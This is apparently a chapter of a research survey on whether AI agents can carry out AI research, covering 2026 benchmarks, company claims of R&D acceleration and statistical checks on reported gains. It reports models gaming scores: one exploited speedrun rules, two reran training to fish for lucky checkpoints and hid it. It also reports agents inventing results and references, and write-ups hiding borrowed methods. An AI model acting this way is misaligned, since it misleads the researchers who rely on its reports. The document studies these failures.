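A better score from a newer model still needs checking. In a similar contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible, Fable proposed five strategies that improved on Hiverge's earlier entry. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that an audit had to separate real improvements from changes that exploited the rules, and that Fable had knowingly made some of the latter. The solution was rerun 200 times.

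## Can agents carry out an open research project?

The speedruns, the kernel contests and TasteVal all gave agents a score to improve, but much research begins without one. In 2026 several groups instead gave agents a research question and compared their results with those of people who had worked on the same question. The agents could usually do the programming, but they rarely matched the human work, and some reported success anyway.

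When an agent's results are scored, it can try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that improve the score, even if it doesn't understand why any of them works. Kirgis and colleagues argue that in an open project the agent must also choose which hypotheses are worth testing, decide what evidence would settle the question, and recognise when an approach has failed and it should start over.

Failures are also harder to interpret in an open project than in an overnight run, where the agent loses five minutes on a change that doesn't lower the loss and then moves on. A negative result in an open project can mean that the idea is wrong, that the experiment was too small to detect the effect, or that the code has a bug, as in the sparse autoencoder project.

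### Rediscovering a published method

To test whether agents have useful ideas of their own, researchers can hide a published method from an agent and see whether it finds something as good. The original paper's evaluation code can score the result, so nobody has to judge the idea itself. PaperBench is the reverse of this test, because the agent gets the method and has to rebuild it.

In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) made five tasks of this kind from papers that the ICML, ICLR and ACL conferences had singled out in 2025. They removed each paper's new method from its code and left the data, the scoring scripts and the older methods it had beaten. To check that they hadn't removed anything else essential, they put each method back and got close to the published scores. The agent had 12 to 24 hours on one GPU, and $10 to $20 of model use, to beat the older methods.

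An agent running GPT-5 attempted each task three times. It beat the older methods in only one of the 15 attempts, and in that one it also beat the paper's own solution. On average it got valid results for 26.5% of the sub-tasks, most of which test a method on a different dataset or in a different setting. It stopped improving after about nine hours. Garikaparthi and colleagues also found that it was impatient and overconfident in weak hypotheses. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 were similarly unreliable. *InnovatorBench*, a separate test of models from the same period, also reports impatience and poor management of resources.

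The one success shows that GPT-5 could occasionally do research at this level. But without ResearchGym's scoring script, a researcher would have had to find the one good attempt among 15, which would have made the success hard to use.

ResearchGym also reports the agent's score as a share of the authors' score, which can make weak results look good. If the older method scores 80 and the authors' new method scores 84, an agent that merely reruns the older method gets 80 ÷ 84 = 95%. A stricter measure, used in the speedrun comparisons, is how much of the gap between the two methods the agent closed. The same agent would then get 0%.

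The research group Epoch AI used the stricter kind of measure in InnovationEval, a test with far more computing power. Owen and Bye published early results in October in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). The hidden paper introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Post-training improves a language model after it has learned to predict text.

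Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method that beat a strong baseline. That was more GPU time than Safdar and Saadeldin's agent used in ten weeks. Neither model had internet access or had seen the SDPO paper in training.

Fable 5 found nothing that helped. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch compared scores at similar training times and counted only the changes the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Owen and Bye think Sol got even this much by copying older methods it had access to.

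Both tests set a high bar, because they compare agents with projects known to have succeeded. Most research projects don't lead to an award-winning paper, and a human team with 3,000 GPU-hours might well have failed to match SDPO too. The results show that agents fall short of good published research, but neither test gave people the same task and budget, so we can't tell how agents compare with a typical researcher.

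### Repeating a run until the score improves

When they couldn't find a better method, both agents in InnovationEval repeated almost identical training runs. Repeating runs raises the best score even if the method does nothing. Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between runs. The best of ten runs will score about 51.5, because the highest of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. An agent that reports only its best run can claim a gain of about 1.5 points.

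Both models wrote in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the model in training that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some metrics, and Sol's write-up left them out.

Owen and Bye call this probable reward hacking, but they leave open whether the models cheated deliberately, were confused or behaved incoherently. Confusion is hard to reconcile with Fable 5's description of what it was doing.

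The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. They gave detailed descriptions of mechanisms that had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work that the models had knowingly built on. Owen and Bye found no direct falsehoods in these descriptions, but anyone relying on them would have believed that both agents had invented something useful. The researchers had to check every result, which uses up much of the time an agent could save.

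In June, METR (2026) had already detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same simple harness. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post before publication, so METR is unlikely to have exaggerated the problem.

### When the models already knew the method

Newer models came out before Epoch finished its report, and their training data probably included the SDPO paper. Epoch tested them anyway, since a model that knows the method only has to make it work.

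GPT-6 Astra used a partial version of SDPO to get the highest score of any model. Its submission didn't mention SDPO or acknowledge that the idea came from existing work, although the model had searched the starting code for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments with negative results. It then presented another change as its main innovation, although that change contributed little to its score. Epoch also gave Fable 5 the paper's text, but the model still fell short of the published result.

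These models had the right idea and still couldn't get the full gain from it, so a lack of ideas can't be the only obstacle. This fits the replication results, in which agents rarely reproduced a paper's main number without the original code. Someone who had never heard of SDPO might also have mistaken Astra's submission for evidence that a model can invent a good training method.

InnovationEval has used only one hidden paper so far, so another paper might have given a different ranking or a smaller gap. Fable 5's result may also understate its abilities. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, which could have affected its work if Epoch used the public version. However, Fable 5 did better than all the other models on the nanoGPT speedrun.

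### The questions of two unpublished papers

In InnovationEval, agents had to find their own way to improve a score. Kirgis and colleagues removed the score in a design they call a shadow evaluation. An agent works on the central question of a paper that is finished but not yet public, and its authors review what the agent writes. The agent can't look up the findings, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

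They ran the test in summer 2026 with two papers submitted to NeurIPS. One paper studies how the personas of language models are structured and how well people can control them. The other develops a detector for distribution shift, which occurs when new data differ from a model's training data. The detector had to work for networks like TabPFN, which make predictions from tables.

For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had five days, later extended to six, $3,000 of model use and additional GPU credit. It could search the web, start subagents, and request reviews from three outside AI services and from a subagent that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form.

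The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper got a 2 and the detector paper a 1. The best mark in any category was 3 out of 4, for the originality of the personas paper. David Africa, who reviewed that paper, called the choice of experiments "bizarre" and said the writing was so hedged that it obscured what the agent had done. Before the results were known, 12 of the study's coauthors had estimated the probability that an agent would earn at least a weak acceptance, and their median estimate was 30%.

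The engineering went much better than the coauthors had predicted. Nine of the 11 had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and fixed all but one of the technical problems by themselves, including repeated crashes on four rented GPU machines caused by a missing system directory. The researchers patched the remaining problem, a bug in the harness.

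The agents also produced a few minor findings that interested the authors. Earlier work had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. In the personas project, the agent found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect.

### Why the papers failed

Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and identified five causes. The agents misjudged how much evidence a good paper needs. Their first hypotheses were sensible, and both authors had begun with similar ones. But the agents tested them on small hand-picked or synthetic datasets and treated a negative result as final. In the detector project, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left.

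A small experiment justifies much less confidence than that. Suppose an idea has a 50% chance of being right, and a test would detect the effect 30% of the time if it were real and raise a false alarm 5% of the time if it weren't. After a negative result, the chance that the idea is right is still

0.70 ÷ (0.70 + 0.95) ≈ 42%

With a larger test that detected a real effect 90% of the time, a negative result would lower the chance that the effect exists to about 10%. The agents had enough time and money for larger tests. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed the detector paper, similarly criticised the agent for concluding that no internal signal could work because the few it tried had not.

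Criticism rarely led the agents to new ideas. The reviewing subagent never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections the authors later made. It pointed out, for example, that six hand-designed statistics could not rule out all others. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Africa observed that the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one.

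Both agents corrected individual experiments, but neither started over or changed its general approach after the first ten hours or so. They routinely used subagents for other work and could have given the question to a new one that knew nothing about the failed attempts. The instructions may have contributed to this failure, because they required a paper and did not let the agent report that it had nothing worth publishing.

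The agents also managed their resources badly. Both used less than half of their model budget, although they could check it at any time. The personas agent set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. One agent declared the work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Kirgis and colleagues suspect that models are bad at estimating how much they can do in an hour because their training data describe how long tasks take people.

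Finally, the agents lost track of their instructions. They later ignored the rules about exploration time that they had acknowledged early on. Both papers ran past NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. Only one agent used its paid credit for the best of the outside reviewing services. The researchers blame compaction, which can drop instructions.

To see whether the harness was the problem, they repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Sol found a dataset with real shifts, which was an improvement, but its experiments were again too small and contributed nothing new. It also mismanaged its budget in the opposite way, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left.

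### How much do the rejections prove?

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Either fact could have made them harsher than ordinary conference reviewers. But their main criticisms don't seem to come from bias, because the agents' own reviewers made many of the same ones and had no rival paper to defend. Kirgis and colleagues released the reviews and most of the material, so other experts can judge for themselves, but withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for the question that was still unpublished.

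The small sample is a more serious limitation. It consists of two main runs, two earlier trial runs on the same questions with the model's reasoning switched off, and the repeat with Sol. Five runs on two questions can show that these failures occur, but not how often. An agent might do better on a question that needs less originality, and much of the work at AI companies may be of that kind.

The original authors also spent months on their papers and used far more GPU time. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that more time would have helped the agents, which left much of their time unused. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result. When they moved an agent to much faster GPUs, the reviewers' average score for its papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26 out of 10.

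The researchers who led the shadow evaluations disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. They chose the questions and interpreted the logs, so their views could have influenced the results. Their coauthors disagreed about whether the agents lacked creativity, reasoned badly or stuck to their first conclusions. The two rejections are less open to interpretation than these explanations.

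### What does an accepted paper show?

Some developers have tested their agents by submitting the agents' papers to conferences whose reviewers don't know who wrote them. The best-known example is the AI Scientist, from Sakana AI, the company behind the AI CUDA Engineer. Its second version proposes ideas, runs experiments in a branching search and writes the paper. According to Kirgis and colleagues, three of its papers went to a workshop at ICLR 2025, and one scored above the threshold for acceptance. Sakana then withdrew that paper, as it had agreed beforehand.

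This was a real achievement for 2025, because the reviewers judged the paper by the same standard as one written by a person. But workshops usually have a lower bar for acceptance than the main conference, and one acceptance in three submissions is weak evidence of how good the system is. Even if each paper had only a 20% chance of acceptance, at least one of three would get in about half the time (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49).

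Reviewers are also inconsistent. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same set of papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Intology's Zochi later got a paper into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, which is a higher bar, though people helped prepare the manuscript and reply to reviewers.

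A developer can exploit this inconsistency by submitting many papers and publicising only the acceptances. Sakana disclosed all three of its submissions, but others may not. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) surveyed 24 systems and found that the developers of a third of them did not state how many attempts they had made and how they had selected the results. Developers will probably be more tempted to publish selectively as papers get cheaper to produce. The agents that Zhang and colleagues tested wrote papers for about $9 each.

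### Reviewing the code and logs as well

Zhang and colleagues built ResearchArena to find out how good agent-written papers are. They gave three coding agents 13 computer science topics and short guidelines for each stage. The agents chose their own questions, ran the experiments and wrote 117 papers.

An AI service called the Stanford Agentic Reviewer first scored the papers without access to the code. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45 out of 10, and human papers submitted to ICLR 2025 averaged 5.42 when weighted by the conference's acceptance rate. The three agents then reviewed every paper along with its code and logs, and the researchers checked the results by hand.

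| | Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | Kimi Code, K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, paper only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score, with code and logs | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that did not match their code or results | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few or too narrow experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that departed from their experimental plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |

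Zhang and colleagues concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. Kimi Code sometimes invented results or reported comparisons it had never run. Claude Code did so occasionally, when an experiment had failed. Codex misreported its work the least of the three, partly because it attempted less and often presented its work as a pilot study.

The fall in the scores doesn't isolate the effect of the code and logs. The reviews with code used different models and instructions from the Stanford service, and nobody had the same reviewers score the papers without the code. The mismatches are stronger evidence, because a reader can't detect an invented number from the paper alone.

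ResearchArena's mismatch rates need a human comparison, which it lacks, because people's papers often differ from their code too, as the audit of NeurIPS papers by Iversen and colleagues showed. The rates also combine wrong settings in the text, a common human error that may not affect the conclusion, with invented comparisons, which can make the whole paper worthless.

The Stanford service was unreliable on human-written papers too. Human reviewers had scored accepted ICLR papers 1.52 points higher than rejected ones, but the service scored them only 0.25 points higher. Zhang and colleagues read its comments, classed each one as favourable or not, and found that it favoured accepting 52% of the papers that people had rejected. The agents in the shadow evaluations used the same service, which recommended accepting their early drafts. They gave its reviews too much weight compared with those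 of stricter reviewers.

Software can do part of this checking. *Beyond the Text* (2026) describes ReAgent, which looks for the code that should support the claims in an agent's paper and runs it to collect evidence. But this only works if the material is available. Of the 24 systems in the *Autonomous Research Agents* survey, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution logs that would let someone retrace a run.

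### Why some agents reported their results honestly

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' code and logs and found no significant reward hacking, in contrast to Epoch AI and Zhang's team. The agents started with more appealing claims and dropped them when the experiments failed. Subagents made up or misrepresented results five times, but the main agent caught every case because it had instructions to check their work.

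The choice of model can't fully explain the difference, because GPT-5.6 Sol hid its reruns in InnovationEval, but in the detector project it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. The two tasks gave it different incentives. In InnovationEval it had to beat a number, and repeating a run was an easy way to do that. The detector project had no such target, and a reviewer could still approve of a paper with a negative result. One run of each kind is too little to be sure that the incentives caused the difference.

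If they did, agents may be least trustworthy when they have a clear score and can't find a real improvement. But the incentives don't explain everything, because Kimi Code invented results in ResearchArena, where it had no fixed score to beat. Honest reporting also didn't make the research good. Zhang and colleagues noticed that AI reviewers gave agents credit for being open about negative results, which human reviewers would not count as a strength in itself.

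### Epoch AI's test of newer models

Most of these tests predate the best models of late 2026. On 17 November, Epoch AI published results for six recent models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any of the tasks. Measured by hand against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The two score roughly the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the index evidently doesn't capture something that matters in this kind of work.

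The newer models still had some of the weaknesses that Kirgis and colleagues described. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They did better at analysing a data centre, a more clearly defined task, on which two Claude models reached the level of a contractor. The test is only indirect evidence about machine-learning research, because Epoch chose the tasks and set the standard itself, and it mostly studies AI rather than developing new training methods.

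Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a particular problem for an agent that works alone, because it has to decide when a result is good enough to stop.

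## What do AI companies say their own agents do, and what can outsiders check?

AI companies also use their models for their own research, often before release and with far more computing power than Epoch AI or a university group has. They report much more success than the tests of open research projects found, but outsiders can't rerun most of this work.

Some of the companies' figures count inputs, such as lines of code or hours of agent time. Others measure a single task, such as making a program faster. Only a few measure how quickly the company's models improve. A company can write ten times as much code without producing a better model any sooner.

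### Code and agent hours

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Infobae (October 2026), citing a securities filing, reported a share of over 90% for September. The remainder includes code that other programs generate automatically, so it isn't all handwritten.

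In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic concedes that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a July note, METR (2026) worked out what it would imply under a standard economic model:

increase in a researcher's output = (increase in code)^(share of time once spent coding)

If researchers used to spend half their time coding, an eightfold increase in code raises their output by a factor of 8^0.5, or 2.83, assuming the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. According to the filing, code per engineer had passed 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter, for which the same formula gives 6.7. That would mean researchers had more than doubled their output in three months. It is more likely that each extra line had become less valuable, though the filing may also count code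 differently.

Anthropic also surveyed 130 of its research employees in March 2026. Their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 trial, which used much older tools, experienced developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but their tasks had taken 19% longer.

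Estimates of speed can also mislead when people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, as METR (2026) explains in its report on a survey of AI users. In April, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says nobody would have done it without AI, so the company gained the fixes but did not save four years of labour.

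According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whatever the agent achieves in it, so an agent that takes twice as long over the same task adds twice as many agent-workdays. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* sensibly interprets the figure as the amount of work that OpenAI hands to agents, not the number of researchers they could replace. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but OpenAI had much more computing power by then.

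OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so the system evidently needs a good deal of direction even on work that would take a person a day. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the agents' output.

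### What "led" and "helped" mean

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude "led", and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate.

Both companies use Epoch AI's list of over sixty research tasks, which divides AI development into six categories, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Each task has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, so an agent that writes all the code but chooses none of the experiments gets credit only for the code. The total still depends on how much weight each task receives, and Epoch AI calls the list a first attempt.

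The 26% also does not convert directly into a gain in speed. If the figure were a share of the time that researchers used to spend, and that part now took no time, the whole job would go 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also assists with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check what Claude does.

OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol "helped" to post-train a smaller model is vaguer still, since helping could mean anything from restarting crashed jobs to designing the training recipe. Kirgis and colleagues point out that Sol's system card, the report on a model's abilities and risks that companies publish at release, does not mention this help. The claim doesn't conflict with Sol's poor result in InnovationEval, where the model had to invent a post-training method, because running a known method is much easier.

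### How companies test research ability

Anthropic gives every new model the same miniature research problem. The model receives code that trains a small language model and must make that code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

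The 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 sets the threshold at that same 4x and describes the training code as CPU-only, so the test leaves out most of what makes large training runs difficult, such as keeping thousands of GPUs busy. Mythos Preview passed the threshold by so much that the threshold is no longer informative. The 52x speedup does not mean that the model is 13 times as good as a person, because nobody has reported how far a person would get in a week. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the original code leaves, and that only comparisons on the same code are meaningful.

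Anthropic has also tested research judgement. It found 129 moments in real sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which knew how the session had ended, then compared each answer with what the researcher did. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's answer better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. At 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been good, it rated the models' answers better about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence that the models improved, but not that they have better judgement than the researchers, because the 129 moments were chosen for the researchers' mistakes.

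The relevant thresholds in the companies' safety policies concern the overall pace of research. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets its highest threshold for self-improvement at full automation of AI research. One sign of this would be a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report discusses whether AI has doubled the speed of its research. No formula converts a 52x speedup of a small program into either measure, so the companies have to rely on judgement and surveys.

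The staff surveys have been weak. According to METR (2026), the system card for Mythos Preview includes a survey in which four of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its harness. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the sample size, wording and framing of the report's staff survey, and objected that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

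### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's best-documented example is AlphaEvolve, which it announced in May 2025. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and an evolutionary algorithm picks the versions to build on. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made an important matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster on average than the engineers' version, and that this shortened Gemini's training time by 1%.

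The two numbers fit together if the kernel took up about 5% of the training time:

0.01 ÷ (1 − 1 ÷ 1.23) ≈ 0.053

Google says AlphaEvolve improved a kernel used to train Gemini, which cut training time by 1%. This claim is more informative than most because it connects a gain on one task to its effect on a real training run. The saving is worth a lot of money to Google, but it makes the next Gemini only slightly faster to train. Outsiders can't repeat the measurement without Gemini's training code and Google's hardware, and they can't tell how many other kernels AlphaEvolve failed to improve.

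### The Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher

Anthropic's most ambitious claim concerns the safety problem of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In these experiments, the strong model learns from the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong. Researchers want it to do nearly as well as if it had learned from correct answers. A method's score is again the share of a gap it closes, here between the weak model's own result and the strong model's result after training on correct answers.

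Two human researchers worked on the problem for about a week and recovered roughly 23%. The Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher, a group of Claude agents that ran in parallel and shared their findings, recovered 97%. The agents ran for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. People chose the problem and created the scoring rubric, and the agents proposed the hypotheses and designed all the experiments.

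The gap between 23% and 97% is too large to dismiss as noise, but the agents had far more time. Two people each working a 40-hour week would put in 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. Anthropic describes the project as open-ended research, but it had a numerical score with a known floor and ceiling, and agents do much better when they have one. In that respect the project is more like the nanoGPT speedrun than the shadow evaluations.

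The winning method also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. This matters more than the unequal budgets, since the research is meant for supervising future models that are stronger than today's. Similarly, the sparse autoencoder project's agent did very well on the benchmark, but the developer could not confirm any gain on real language models.

### Are the models improving faster?

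If agents speed up AI research, new models should improve faster. METR spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, looking for evidence of this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use.

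METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave a figure of 1.4. METR suggests this figure is lower because the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

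METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's contribution. The 80% figure is much less certain than the benchmark trend, because nobody can observe Anthropic without Claude. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's evaluators were confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that they thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025.

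According to Globaia's summary of METR's findings, most of the estimated speedup comes from AI that assists researchers rather than from agents doing the research alone. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, although staff described "signs of life".

OpenAI published a different measure of outcomes on 22 November, alongside Pachocki's proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It records the loss that OpenAI's models reached in pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which the models had not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 through 2025.

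This is surprising because progress on this measure normally slows down. Researchers usually describe the relation between loss and computing power with a scaling law of this form:

loss = *E* + *a* × compute^(−*b*)

*E* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute can remove, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to earlier models. If compute grows by the same factor every year, the part above *E* shrinks by the same percentage every year, so the loss falls by less each year.

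A faster fall could have come from a sudden increase in compute, better data, a larger share of code in the training text or a new architecture, and people, agents or both could have been responsible for any of these. METR's calculation measures the size of the acceleration, not its cause. To isolate the agents' contribution, OpenAI would need to know what its researchers would have achieved in the same months, with the same chips, but without agents. It did not train a second series of models that way, which would be extremely expensive. A cheaper option would be to assign agents at random to some smaller research projects and withhold them from others, but this would miss any effect that depends on the whole company using them.

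### Secrecy and outside evaluators

Very little of the evidence behind these claims is public:

| Claim | Who or what produced the figure | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of merged code | Anthropic's attribution software | The code's version history |
| Claude led 26% of research and development | Claude models | The rated tasks, with a sample graded by people |
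| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | OpenAI's usage records | The records, including failed and duplicate work |
| AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% | Google's timings | Gemini's training code and hardware |
| Agents recovered 97% of the supervision gap | A score designed by Anthropic staff | A rerun on new data and larger models |
| Anthropic's models improve about twice as fast | METR, mostly from Anthropic's data | The evidence that Anthropic redacted |

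The companies have a plausible reason for this secrecy. A full log of experiments would tell competitors which ideas work and which to avoid. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to keep confidential details from speeding up its competitors' work. OpenAI says it has to balance openness against security and the protection of proprietary information. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes or training duration of several of their largest models. But secrecy would also protect an exaggerated claim, and readers have no way to tell whether it is doing so.

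An outside evaluator with access can partly solve this problem. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's text, but METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing parts. METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic wrote in the public version of the August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

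In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone who read only the public report could not have known how close the judgment about the threshold was.

Evaluators still depend on the companies for access. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment but received free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. Lorica points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Anthropic says it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to its own risk-assessment teams'. If these organisations work separately, the public would not have to rely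 on one group's judgement of evidence that isn't public.

Some checks would reveal no trade secrets. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies track several measures of how far AI has automated their research, and share the most sensitive ones only with governments or auditors. Anthropic reports that Claude Code succeeded in 76% of its staff's most open-ended sessions in May, but a Claude model graded the sessions. An auditor could grade a random sample by hand and publish only how often the human grades matched the model's.

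## How can a reader test a reported gain?

Readers of public reports can't inspect a company's records, but they can catch many false gains with some arithmetic and a few questions. The easiest check is whether the gain could be noise.

### Is the gain larger than the noise?

A reader first needs to know how much the loss varies when nothing has changed. For the nanoGPT speedrun, this follows from Prime Intellect's rule that eight runs must beat the target by an average of 0.00141, which a recipe no better than the target would do about once in a thousand attempts. In a normal distribution, a result that lucky lies 3.09 standard errors from the mean. The standard error of an eight-run average is the noise of a single run divided by √8, so the seed noise is:

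0.00141 × √8 ÷ 3.09 ≈ 0.0013

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes that do nothing, trains once with each and reports the best result. The best of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations from the mean, so with a standard deviation of 0.0013, the agent will appear to have lowered the loss by about 0.003.

| Worthless changes tried | Best draw, in standard deviations | Apparent gain in loss |
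|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.0020 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.0033 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.0042 |

The calculation assumes independent runs, with noise that is normally distributed and equally large for every recipe. In real searches, many changes make the model worse, which leaves fewer candidates that could score best by luck, but occasional extreme results can make the best score look better than in the table.

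A reader can also compare the number of changes an agent kept with the number expected from noise. If all the changes are worthless, every run so far is equally likely to be the best, so the second run beats the first with probability 1/2, the third beats both with probability 1/3, and so on. After a baseline run and 100 worthless changes, a keep-or-restore agent will have kept 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2 of them on average. O'Reilly published an account of an autoresearch run in which the agent kept nine of 40 changes, discarded 28 and crashed on three. Noise alone would produce about three keeps, so some of the nine were probably real improvements, but a reader can't tell which ones from the count.

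To find out, the practitioner should freeze the winning recipe and run it and the starting recipe on fresh seeds, meaning seeds that played no part in choosing the winner. With *n* runs of each, the standard error of the difference is:

seed noise × √(2 ÷ *n*)

Eight runs of each recipe give a standard error of 0.00065 for the difference between their averages, so a real gain of 0.0013 would be two standard errors. Detecting a gain of 0.001 at the same threshold would take about 14 runs of each. The practitioner must choose the seeds beforehand and report every result, because selecting the best runs could again inflate the gain.

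Paired seeds can make this cheaper, as some of Prime Intellect's agents discovered. When both recipes train from the same seeds, the formula becomes:

standard error = seed noise × √(2 × (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*)

Here *r* is the correlation between the two recipes' losses across seeds. If *r* is 0.75, a quarter as many runs are enough. Pairing works best for small changes. If a change alters the shape of the network, the same seed no longer produces the same starting weights, and *r* may be close to zero.

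What the seed controls also matters. In *Scaling Ladder*, a public set of models by jkminder, the seed sets both the starting weights and the order of the training data. The set contains 24 nanochat-type models, in three sizes with eight seeds each, so anyone can measure seed noise without training a model.

### Luck with the validation data

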